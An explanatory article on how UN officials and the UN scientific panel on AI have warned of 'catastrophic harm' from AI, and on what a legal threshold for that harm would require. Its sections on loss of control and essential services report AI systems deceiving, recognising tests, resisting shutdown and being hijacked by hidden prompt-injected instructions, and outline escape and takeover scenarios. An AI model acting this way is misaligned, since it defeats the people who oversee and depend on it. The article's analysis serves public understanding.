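# UN warnings of catastrophic harm from AI, and what a legal threshold for it would need to say

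## What is a legal threshold, and who speaks for the UN on AI?

On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly had appointed that February, released its first report on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm". The General Assembly did not define that phrase when it set up the Panel, and no UN definition has appeared since. A speaker can warn of catastrophe without saying how many deaths would amount to one, but a legislature that wants to attach a duty or a fine to the word has to be more exact or name someone who will decide.

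### Harm, risk and thresholds

Harm is damage to people, to property or to anything else that the law protects. A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does; a car at speed is a hazard even if it gets home safely. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, and probability is how likely it is to happen. Risk combines the two. Engineers and insurers often do this by multiplication:

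risk = probability × severity

On this formula, a one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-ten-million chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Many people would not treat these as the same risk, which is one reason some laws put the gravest harms in a separate category. The phrase "catastrophic harm" describes severity only roughly and does not specify a probability.

A legal threshold is a test in the law that triggers a duty, a power or a penalty when the facts meet it. A speed limit is a familiar example. On a road with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, only the car's speed counts, and a camera can measure it. A driver who exceeds the limit is liable to a fine even if nobody else was on the road. "Careless driving" is also a threshold, but a court has to decide whether the driver fell below the standard of a competent and careful one, which may depend on fog, traffic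 or a wet surface. Lawyers call the first kind of test a rule and the second a standard. The speed limit is easy to apply, and its results are easy to predict, but it penalises a harmless driver at four in the morning and not one who does 45 in thick fog. The careless driving test can cover the driver in the fog, but only after an argument in court about what careful people do.

Neither offence requires an injury. British law also has an offence of causing death by careless driving, which carries up to five years in prison and which prosecutors can charge only after somebody has died. The driving may be identical, but this offence applies to harm that has happened rather than harm that might happen. A court dealing with past harm has to establish the damage and trace it to a cause. When the harm has not happened, somebody has to forecast it, and the person facing the penalty will say that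 the forecast was wrong.

With cars, a legal system can use both. Courts can punish drivers and compensate victims after a crash, and the punishment can deter other drivers. This works much less well for a harm so large that no defendant could pay for it and no society would want to learn from the first instance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. A legal threshold met only after an AI catastrophe could still determine who is punished or who pays, but it could not provide the prevention that the UN warnings call for.

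The Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, contains several types of threshold, which are useful examples because none concerns technology. Article 19 sets a numerical limit, like a speed limit. A member state loses its vote in the General Assembly if its unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the state could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The provision is still in use. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the UN's summary of the meeting that appointed the Panel, also records that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had paid enough to bring their arrears below the Article 19 threshold.

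Under Article 33, states in a dispute that is "likely to endanger" international peace must first of all seek a peaceful solution, so their duty depends on a forecast. Article 39 gives the Security Council the power to recommend or order measures if it determines that there is a "threat to the peace" or a "breach of the peace". The Council may therefore act on harm that is feared (a threat) or harm that has already happened (a breach). The drafters did not define these terms or attach a number to them, and left the Council to decide when they apply.

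So a vague term can work as a legal threshold, as long as the text specifies who applies it and what happens when it is met. UN officials and experts have used "catastrophic harm" without defining it or specifying who would decide whether it has been met and what would happen then.

The Panel notes that leading developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds the companies define internally. Crossing one of these thresholds has a real consequence, but they are not legal thresholds in the sense used here. The company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can change it unless a statute obliges the company to keep to what it wrote.

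### Who can bind a state, and who can only advise

Of the UN bodies and officials that speak on AI, only the Security Council could order a state to act on it. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. The two states with the most to lose from a binding decision on frontier AI can therefore each veto it.

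Even Security Council resolutions are not all binding, and commentators disagree about which ones are. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* says that UN resolutions generally create no mandatory obligations, except those adopted under Chapter VII of the Charter, the chapter that begins with Article 39. *Binding or Not?* (2024), an article on the legal status of Council resolutions, traces the binding power to Article 25, which is outside Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, took the broader view in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, holding that Article 25 is not confined to Chapter VII and that whether a resolution binds depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes. A resolution in which the Council only expressed concern about AI would almost certainly not be binding.

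The General Assembly has a wider remit and less power. Each of the 193 member states has one vote, and under Articles 10 to 14 the Assembly may discuss nearly anything and make recommendations. It can make binding decisions about the UN itself, including its budget, each member's contribution, elections of states to other UN bodies and the creation of new bodies such as the Panel, but it cannot require a government to regulate a company. UNA-UK, a British association that promotes the UN's work, describes Assembly resolutions as non-binding but reflecting the weight of world opinion, which seems fair.

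The Guide to Humanitarian Law observes that vague wording chosen to win consensus often leaves a resolution without legal obligations, whereas precise recommendations can have an impact. A phrase like "catastrophic harm" is easy for many governments to accept because it is vague, but that vagueness would also make it hard for a court to use.

States could also define catastrophic harm in a treaty, which would bind those that ratified it regardless of what the General Assembly or the Security Council did. If the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction over a dispute between those states, it could apply the definition, and its judgment would bind the parties to the case under Article 94 of the UN Charter. The Assembly and the Council may also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question, which would carry authority but not be binding.

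The Secretary-General, António Guterres, is the UN's best-known voice and in law its "chief administrative officer". He runs the Secretariat and does not make rules for states. His most notable independent power is in Article 99, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that "in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. This threshold is very low, since it requires only his opinion that a threat is possible, not proof. The consequence is also slight, because the Council can choose to do nothing. When Guterres urged leaders, in the press release on the Panel's report, to act together and without delay, he was not using Article 99, and no government would have broken the law by ignoring him.

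The High Commissioner for Human Rights ranks below the Secretary-General and works under his authority. The UN General Assembly's *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), a resolution of December 1993, sets the terms of the post. It gives the High Commissioner principal responsibility for human rights among UN officials, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The job is to make recommendations to UN bodies, advise states that ask for help and keep up a dialogue with all governments, while respecting their sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction. The resolution does not let the High Commissioner order a state to act. If the High Commissioner says that some use of AI violates human rights, any obligation on a state to stop it comes from the human rights treaties the state has joined, or from other law, and would exist without the statement.

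A warning from any of these people creates no legal duty by itself. It may later serve as evidence, for instance that a government or company knew of a danger, but a court would have to judge that knowledge against a duty that comes from somewhere else.

### The Panel and the Global Dialogue

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets out the Panel's mandate. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), an annual meeting of governments and others with a stake in AI. The Panel must synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs where it sees a need. It may therefore report how much is known about a danger, but may not tell governments what to do, including where to set a legal threshold. It could still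 supply much of the evidence for one, such as how capable models are and how often safeguards fail.

The Assembly also limited both bodies to the non-military domain, so the Panel left military AI and lethal autonomous weapons out of its report. It also considers the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate to the extent that such use concerns the military domain. The UN's own scientists may therefore not be allowed to assess some of the worst outcomes people associate with an AI catastrophe.

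Members serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose his list of 40 after an open call, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but when the appointments came before it on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The British representative supported the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for handling differences of opinion.

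As the resolution requires, the members elected one co-chair from a developed country, Bengio, and one from a developing country, Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members first met in March 2026, about three months before the report. As UN "experts on mission", they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Their secretariat, however, belongs to the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, coordinates it, but the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

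Because of this arrangement, the report includes a disclaimer that it "does not represent the views of the United Nations", or of any government. It represents a broad consensus of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Bengio's statement about catastrophic harm is even less official, since he made it under his own name in a press release. It is accurate to say that a co-chair of a UN panel gave the warning and that the UN published it, but saying that the UN "has found" that AI may cause catastrophic harm would overstate this.

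Governments respond to the Panel's evidence at the Global Dialogue. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes the Panel's role as scientific evidence and the Dialogue's as policy dialogue. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, first in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and next in New York in May 2027. Companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments. In the resolution, the Assembly called the Dialogue "a platform to discuss" cooperation and gave it no power to adopt rules. The Dialogue's regular output is a summary by its two co-chairs.

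The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting are also to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which member states first promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly will hold that review during the session that opens in September 2027, when it may also decide whether the two bodies continue. A shared definition of catastrophic harm could enter UN practice this way, but only as an understanding between governments. Making it a legal threshold would require a treaty, a binding Council decision or national legislation.

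## What have UN leaders said about catastrophic harm from AI?

A shared definition of catastrophic harm would have to start from words that UN leaders have used loosely. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" in 2023. Yoshua Bengio spoke of "catastrophic harm" in July 2026, and two months later Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". None of them said how much damage he meant. They also made different kinds of claim. Saying that AI might cause such harm is different from saying that scientists cannot rule it out, but news reports have tended to treat the two claims as the same.

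### Warnings from 2017 to 2024

According to Johnson's article for the UN's news service, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Guterres began calling for AI rules in 2017, when he told the General Assembly that the technology could affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". His language was much graver on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. He said that terrorists, criminals or states using AI maliciously could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and that the creators of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks".

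Guterres made the claim about death and destruction himself, but he attributed the claim about catastrophic and existential risks to the industry. He said that failing to act on the industry's warning would be a dereliction of responsibility to present and future generations. He did not explain what would make a risk catastrophic, or how a catastrophic risk would differ from an existential one.

The words "catastrophic" and "harm" appeared together that November in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed outside the UN, at an AI safety summit in England. The declaration says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Both the United States and China signed it, but it is a political statement and not legally binding. It ranks catastrophic harm above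 serious harm without specifying where catastrophic harm begins.

The British hosts also asked Bengio to lead an international review of the evidence on AI safety. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Panel cites repeatedly in its report. Bengio therefore connects Bletchley to the UN warning of 2026, although nothing shows that he took the phrase from the declaration.

Guterres returned to the Security Council on 19 December 2024, this time to warn of the danger of combining AI with nuclear weapons. He said that the fate of humanity must never be left to the "black box" of an algorithm. He objected to letting a machine make the decision, however well it might make it. A nuclear war would clearly be catastrophic, even without a definition of the term. The Panel could not have assessed this warning because the General Assembly excluded military matters from the Panel's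 work.

### What the Panel and its co-chairs said on 1 July 2026

In the United Nations press release that accompanied the Panel's report, Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "as capabilities continue to increase". He said AI might cause this harm "either on its own or due to malicious users".

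The condition about capabilities makes the sentence mainly a statement about systems that are more capable than today's. The ending is also narrower than the Bletchley governments' wording, which covered deliberate or unintentional harm and so would include an accident caused by a careless company. Bengio mentioned AI acting on its own and people using it maliciously, and it is unclear whether this covers a well-meaning operator who connects an unreliable system to a power grid. That hardly matters in a press release, but if a legislature copied the wording into a statute, the operator's lawyers would be sure to raise it.

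The sentence does not appear in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which used the word "catastrophic" twice in 58 pages and never used a related word such as "catastrophe". In the executive summary, the Panel warned that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The examples that follow include fraud, financial manipulation and biotechnology, which is too wide a range to show what the Panel would count as a catastrophe.

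The exact phrase "catastrophic harm" appears later, in a passage on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. The Panel wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to account for attribution and operational control, or roughly who is answerable for what an agent does and who can stop it. The aim is for society to "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm".

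For anyone drafting a law, this is probably the more useful sentence of the two, because it concerns particular systems and covers both building and deploying them. It also comes close to calling for a red line, which is surprising from a body that the General Assembly told not to prescribe policy. But the word "potential" would be hard to apply, because a general-purpose model that can write software and explain chemistry has some potential to contribute to a great deal of harm. Unless the law said how much potential was too much, regulators could use such a test to ban nearly every advanced model or none, depending on how strict they were.

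The Panel did not define "catastrophic" in either passage. The report has no glossary, but the Panel explained many other terms in the text, including "evaluation awareness" (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) and the "liar's dividend" (the benefit dishonest people get from deepfakes, because real evidence becomes easier to deny). The word "existential" does not appear in the report. Perhaps the report's clearest example of a catastrophe is a pandemic deliberately created with the help of AI, which the Panel listed among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions.

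The Panel's executive summary makes a different claim about guarantees. It says that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of such violations is accumulating. The same paragraph mentions catastrophic outcomes, and Bengio's sentence in the press release combines them with the missing guarantee. The inference is reasonable if the instructions are ones that prevent a catastrophe. But an agent that deletes the wrong file also violates its instructions, so evidence of violations does not yet show how severe the harm could be.

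At the launch that day, Bengio kept closer to the report. In the automatic United Nations transcript of the briefing, which is not an official record, he repeats the report's warning about catastrophic outcomes almost word for word and says that there are no known technical guarantees that AI will follow "our instructions, norms, or laws". The transcript does not include the sentence from the press release.

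Much of what Bengio said at the briefing was about uncertainty. He said that progress in AI might plateau or continue at an exponential rate, and that governments should make decisions that hold up in either case. Some people inside AI companies think AI could begin designing its own successors within 18 months or two years. Bengio called himself agnostic about this, but warned that "this could happen and we're not ready". His warning was about a sudden acceleration in AI research, which might or might not end in catastrophe. A reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether the Panel should be able to say that a given direction "could be the end of humanity". Bengio replied that scientists distort the truth when they mix it with preferences, and he did not adopt the phrase.

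Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, gave the reporters three headlines: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. Catastrophic harm was not among them. She also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on it. She said the members negotiated hardest over the most contested findings. The report's two uses of "catastrophic" went through that process, which a quotation in a press release does not have to do, so they are better evidence of what the Panel as a whole thinks than Bengio's more famous sentence.

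Ressa's quotation in the press release was in some ways stronger than his. She said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. Calling a risk "too high" implies that some level would be acceptable, but she did not say what level. Her mention of "our species" also comes close to existential risk, which the Panel did not raise by name.

Guterres was milder. He said in the press release that "the risks are real", and at the launch he spoke only of "the harm" that AI can cause. He also said "We can no longer say we did not know", but did not specify what governments now know.

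### "Cannot guarantee", "may lead to" and "could"

Five days later, a third version appeared in the timeline accompanying Johnson's article on the Geneva meeting. Johnson wrote that the Panel had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The quoted words are Bengio's, but "could" is not. The timeline also dates the warning to June 2026, but the report came out on 1 July.

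An everyday example shows why the verb matters. Suppose a walker brings home a basket of wild mushrooms that nobody in the house can identify. Saying that nobody can guarantee they are safe to eat describes what the people in the house know, and it would be true even if every mushroom were harmless. Saying that the mushrooms could kill someone is normally a claim about the mushrooms, and whoever makes it should have some reason to think that one of them is poisonous. A doctor might say instead that more people are picking mushrooms than know how to identify them, and that this may lead to deaths. She would be naming a cause that people can do something about, without claiming anything about this particular basket.

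The statements about AI differ in the same way. Bengio's sentence describes the limits of scientific knowledge. The sentence in the Panel's executive summary gives a cause, that risk management has fallen behind capabilities, and suggests a remedy, since people could in principle close the gap. The timeline makes a claim about AI itself.

| Wording | Whose words | What the claim is about | What would defeat it |
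|---|---|---|---|
| Science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm | Bengio | The state of scientific knowledge | A proof, or a method of testing, good enough to rule the harm out |
| A gap in risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | The Panel | A cause and its possible result | Evidence that such a gap could not end in catastrophe (if the gap closes, the warning lapses) |
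| AI "could" cause catastrophic harm | Johnson | What AI is able to do | Evidence that AI has no means of causing such harm |

The timeline paraphrases Bengio fairly if its "could" means only that scientists cannot rule out a catastrophe. But "could" can also mean that AI has the means to cause one, or soon will. Bengio may well believe this too, though it does not follow from what he said. Most people reading a timeline of warnings would probably take the word in this stronger sense, and they could not tell from the timeline that Bengio was speaking about what happens as capabilities increase.

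Each version would lead a legislature toward a different kind of law. If the problem is that nobody can guarantee safety, the natural response is to make developers produce better evidence before they release a model. If the problem is a gap in risk management, the law might require companies to have particular safeguards, whether or not anyone could show that a given model was dangerous. A government that relied on the claim that AI could cause catastrophic harm would need to say which AI could cause it and how. None of the three versions includes a probability, so none would satisfy a law that required the harm to be likely.

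### How the phrase reached the headlines

Other changes to Bengio's sentence came before and after the timeline. On 1 July, UN News' *‘The science is here’* quoted him accurately and by name, but put the quotation under the subheading "Better world or catastrophic harm?", as if these were the two possible outcomes. The same article reported Ressa as saying that the risks to societies, security and the human species were "already" too high. Her statement in the press release does not contain "already", and she made it while describing what would follow if the world stayed on its present path.

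Le Poidevin, Reuters' correspondent in Geneva, reported the same day that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, "meaning there are no guarantees" that it will not cause catastrophic harm. She attributed the warning to the Panel, whereas the press release had attributed it to Bengio. She also gave a different reason for the lack of guarantees. Bengio had cited evidence that AI systems deceive people, while she cited the lag in science and policy. Bengio had mentioned that lag too, but in a separate sentence.

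Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, ran the Reuters story under a new headline, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). The new headline adds the condition "unchecked" and replaces "harm" with "risks". The second change would matter in a law, because a law against creating a catastrophic risk would apply much earlier than a law against causing catastrophic harm.

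By 5 July, the phrase "catastrophic harm" was in a UN headline. The UN News story, republished by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), opens with the question of whether AI can benefit humanity without causing such harm, which it describes as central to the Geneva meeting. The Assembly had given that meeting a much broader agenda. The headline refers to "warnings", but Bengio is the only person in the article who uses the phrase, in the same sentence that appears in the press release.

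The story, presented as interviews with four people, shows how unreliable attribution had become within a few days. Three consecutive sentences under Ressa's name, beginning "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand", are identical to sentences the press release had attributed to Guterres. Ressa may have chosen to repeat them, but an editing mistake seems more likely. Anyone who quotes the Panel's co-chair from this article could therefore be quoting the Secretary-General.

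The claim appeared in its strongest form on 7 July, in an article on the technology site eWeek headlined *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Shein (2026) wrote that a scientific assessment published by the UN, which she dated to 6 July, had reached the "startling conclusion" that no one can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. She called this a "finding" of the Panel, which has 40 members, but it had begun less than a week earlier as one scientist's remark about the limits of knowledge.

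The reporters were right that the Panel had warned of catastrophe. Its report uses the terms "catastrophic outcomes" and "catastrophic harm", and Bengio was speaking as its co-chair. It was also reasonable for a news agency to treat the official press release as a guide to what the Panel thought. But the Panel found that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, not that nobody can guarantee against catastrophic harm. It said separately that poor risk management may lead to catastrophe.

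### Guterres and Türk since the report

Guterres addressed the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. Johnson reports that he called for far-reaching controls on AI and warned that chips designed for civilian use were shifting to the battlefield. He also argued for common standards, saying that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, and that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one".

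Guterres made his most exact demands about children. Under the AI Child Safety Pledge he asked countries to adopt, no company would deploy a system accessible to children without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight, or let its AI generate sexual images of children. A system that detected signs of distress in a child would have to stop and connect the child to a person who could help. A regulator could check compliance with most of these demands. Guterres offered nothing as specific about catastrophe. This may be because people can already see what AI does to children and say what companies should stop doing, which is much harder with an event that has never happened.

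Türk went further than Guterres when he opened a session of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September. Türk (2026), in *HRC 63*, said that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity", a worry he attributed to "industry insiders" and said he shared. Like Guterres in 2023, he relied on the industry for the gravest claim. He did not cite the Panel for it, although he welcomed the Panel's creation in the same speech. Saying that AI "could pose" an existential risk is also more cautious than it sounds, because a risk is already only a possibility of extinction or something comparable.

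Türk then gave an example of where he would draw a line, saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Of the statements by UN officials described here, this comes closest to a test that someone could apply to a frontier model. It depends on what the system does, not on how much damage follows, so a regulator would not have to wait for a disaster. It might also apply sooner than he intended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have already violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. If that counted, regulators would have to consider whether some existing models were too powerful.

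Türk also called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". This is hard to reconcile with Bengio's statement that science cannot currently guarantee the absence of catastrophic harm. If Türk meant scientific proof that a model is safe, no developer could supply it now, and a law that required it would in effect ban advanced AI until the science improved. He may have meant something weaker, such as firm commitments that outsiders can check, because he went on to ask for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He also wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the English transcript of the speech.

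Guterres promised the Council that he would soon write to AI companies to urge them to reduce the risks within their control, and his letter followed on 14 September. On 16 September, he warned of a "gigantic disaster". The phrase was more dramatic than any he had used at the launch in July but, like the terms already in use, it was undefined. The Security Council took up AI again on 23 September.

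Guterres did not use the phrase "catastrophic harm" in any of the statements described here. He came closest in 2023, when he passed on AI developers' warning about "catastrophic and existential risks". Quoting him as the source of the phrase would therefore be a mistake, even though the UN's own news service has done more than anyone to spread it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will be free to adopt, define or drop the phrase.

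Donald Trump, the US president, whose government voted against the Panel's appointment in February, has rejected the warnings.

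## Which harms do the warnings cover?

Most of the speakers gave few examples of the events they had in mind, which makes their warnings hard for a government to weigh. Türk gave the most vivid example in an open letter of 14 September to governments and AI companies. He wrote that whole populations could be left without drinking water, heating and financial services if AI agents failed, the Greek news site Newsbeast reported. Such a failure could happen without a terrorist or a hostile machine.

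A law to prevent that would have to cover the companies that run water and power networks, while a law to stop someone from using AI to create a pandemic would deal more with who can use a model and what information it provides. It therefore helps to sort the harms by how they come about: malicious use, loss of control, the failure of essential services, war, and slow damage to society. These categories overlap, since a hacker could hijack an agent that runs a water plant, but the evidence for them differs greatly.

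### Malicious use

The fear about biology is that AI will make up for a lack of expertise by explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen to somebody who wants to start an epidemic. They would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. If they managed that, the infection would spread without further effort, so a small group could kill a very large number of people. A chemical weapon does not reproduce, so the harm is limited by how much the attacker can make and release.

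The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites studies showing that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. The Panel could not say how large the resulting risk is. So there is some evidence that AI makes an attack easier to attempt, but very little about how often an attempt would succeed.

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. A model can read a program's code, find a flaw that nobody has repaired and write software that exploits it. An attacker can then use that software against any machine whose owner has not installed a fix. The Panel describes tests in spring 2026 in which models including Anthropic's Mythos found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed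 packets. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

Defenders can use the same skill. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel also reports that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks, but it describes no attack that came close to a catastrophe. The harm from these models will depend partly on whether defenders fix flaws before attackers find them.

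Malicious use also includes harms that already affect many people. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children across 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. None of the UN speakers called this catastrophic, although the evidence for this harm is far better than for a pandemic made with AI.

### Loss of control

Loss of control would probably begin with an agent that seemed to work well. Developers train an agent by rewarding results, and it may learn to get those results in unintended ways. If the agent can recognise a test, it may behave differently during it, and the developers will miss the problem. They then give the agent more access and less supervision. By the time somebody notices that it is acting against instructions, people may be unable to stop it.

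Models' resistance to shutdown and their ability to recognise tests are evidence for several of these steps. The Panel adds that testing agents one at a time cannot reveal what happens when many of them interact, which may include conflict or collusion.

The Panel also thinks AI's growing role in AI research makes loss of control more likely, because people will find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, agents outperform human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel considers these results a minimum for what agents can do now, because models have improved since.

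The Panel's evidence on shutdown came from laboratories. Later in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, and a spokeswoman for Türk's office cited that incident after his September speech, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* (2026). The incident makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as artificial. But a break-in would become a catastrophe only if the agents reached something that could kill people or cripple an economy, and nobody could stop them in time.

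### Failure of essential services

The loss of water and heating that Türk describes could result from a series of ordinary business decisions. A utility lets AI agents run part of its network because they are cheaper than staff. Other utilities and banks also start using agents, often from the same few suppliers. Then a faulty update, or an instruction an attacker has hidden in something the agents read, makes them all do the wrong thing. The staff who once ran the system by hand have left. Other services fail in turn, because water pumps need electricity and banks need communications.

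The Panel describes no such outage, but it has evidence of the weaknesses. Attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The three largest companies that offer AI models over the internet reportedly hold more than 60% of the world market, so a fault at one of them could affect many customers at once. The Panel also warns that institutions designed to oversee software with a person in charge do not fit agents that can cause harm with no person in charge.

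The Panel's best example of a plain malfunction is much smaller in scale. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A mistake like that could kill a patient, but it would have to be repeated many times, or affect a system many people depend on, to become the kind of event Türk described. His forecast is plausible, and how severe the harm would be depends mostly on how long the services stay down.

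### War and nuclear command

Türk also wrote that AI is already making wars faster and weakening the safeguards on weapons of mass destruction. News reports differ on which safeguards he meant. Newsbeast refers to safeguards on developing such weapons, the Turkish report *BM Komiseri Türk'ten yapay zeka riskleriyle mücadele için acil ve anlamlı eylem* to those on launching them, and the Albanian-language Mesazhi's *Shefi i OKB-së për të Drejtat e Njeriut thirrje për veprime* to those on using them. The difference matters because inspectors and export controls guard against development, while the main safeguard against a mistaken launch is a person who can refuse to carry it out.

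A nuclear war could begin with an AI system that analyses satellite and radar data and wrongly reports an attack. Commanders may have only minutes to check the report, and may trust a system that has been right before. If they launch, the other side will probably retaliate. Guterres's demand that humans keep control of the decision to launch is meant to prevent this, but it would help only if commanders had enough time and information to disagree with the system.

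The Panel is not allowed to study military AI, so governments that want a scientific assessment of what may be the gravest harm on the list will have to get it elsewhere.

### Slow damage to society

Disinformation does its damage gradually. AI makes false content easy to produce and to adapt to each reader. As more of it circulates, people find it harder to tell what is real, and liars can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Propagandists can also fake wide public agreement. Eventually, a society may lack the shared facts it needs to debate policy or accept an election result.

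Experiments support the claim that AI can persuade people. The Panel cites research in which extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and a laboratory study in which one model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The evidence from real elections is weaker. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, but that count does not show whether the deepfakes changed any votes. The Panel says in its general findings that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but notes in its case studies that experts disagree about AI's part in such cases.

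Power becomes concentrated because frontier models are expensive to develop. The few companies that can afford the computing power build the best models and use them to help build the next ones. Everyone else comes to depend on systems they cannot inspect or change, and a company or its government could threaten to withdraw access. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. These figures are good evidence that the industry is concentrated, but the Panel's further claim that concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" is a forecast.

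At the launch, Bengio said the forecast depends on how the technology develops. If AI capabilities soon level off, he said, other countries will catch up. But if progress remains exponential, the gap will probably grow, and economic and military power could become "a tool of domination", according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

The harm to mental health comes partly from flattery. People prefer chatbots that agree with them, so companies that want long conversations have a reason to make chatbots agreeable. Such a chatbot may confirm a vulnerable user's paranoid or suicidal thoughts when a friend would object or call for help. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, according to the Panel, and studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Its executive summary links such behaviour to "documented deaths". The more detailed passages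 rely on court cases and on a mother's testimony to Congress about her 14-year-old son. The deaths are documented, but the plaintiffs still have to prove how far the chatbots caused them.

### Which harms do the speakers call catastrophic?

The speakers chose very different words for these harms.

| Harm | Gravest description |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | "Catastrophic harm" (Bengio) |
| Loss of control | "Existential risk" (Türk) |
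| Failure of essential services | Part of Türk's warning about "existential risks" |
| AI in nuclear command | A danger to the fate of humanity (Guterres) |
| Disinformation and concentrated power | "Foundational threats to democratic society" (the Panel) |
| Harm to mental health | "Serious harm" (the Panel) |

The warnings differ most on disinformation. The "malicious users" in Bengio's press statement could include propagandists, though "catastrophic harm" suggests something more violent. At the launch, he mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" and then immediately listed cyberattacks, biological risks and disinformation that threatens democracy. Ressa said the dangers "are happening now", and that poisoned information was the part that kept her up at night.

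In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres drew "a single lesson" from the report: governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy, spoke in the United Nations press release about displaced workers, inequality and communities that depend on systems designed without them in mind.

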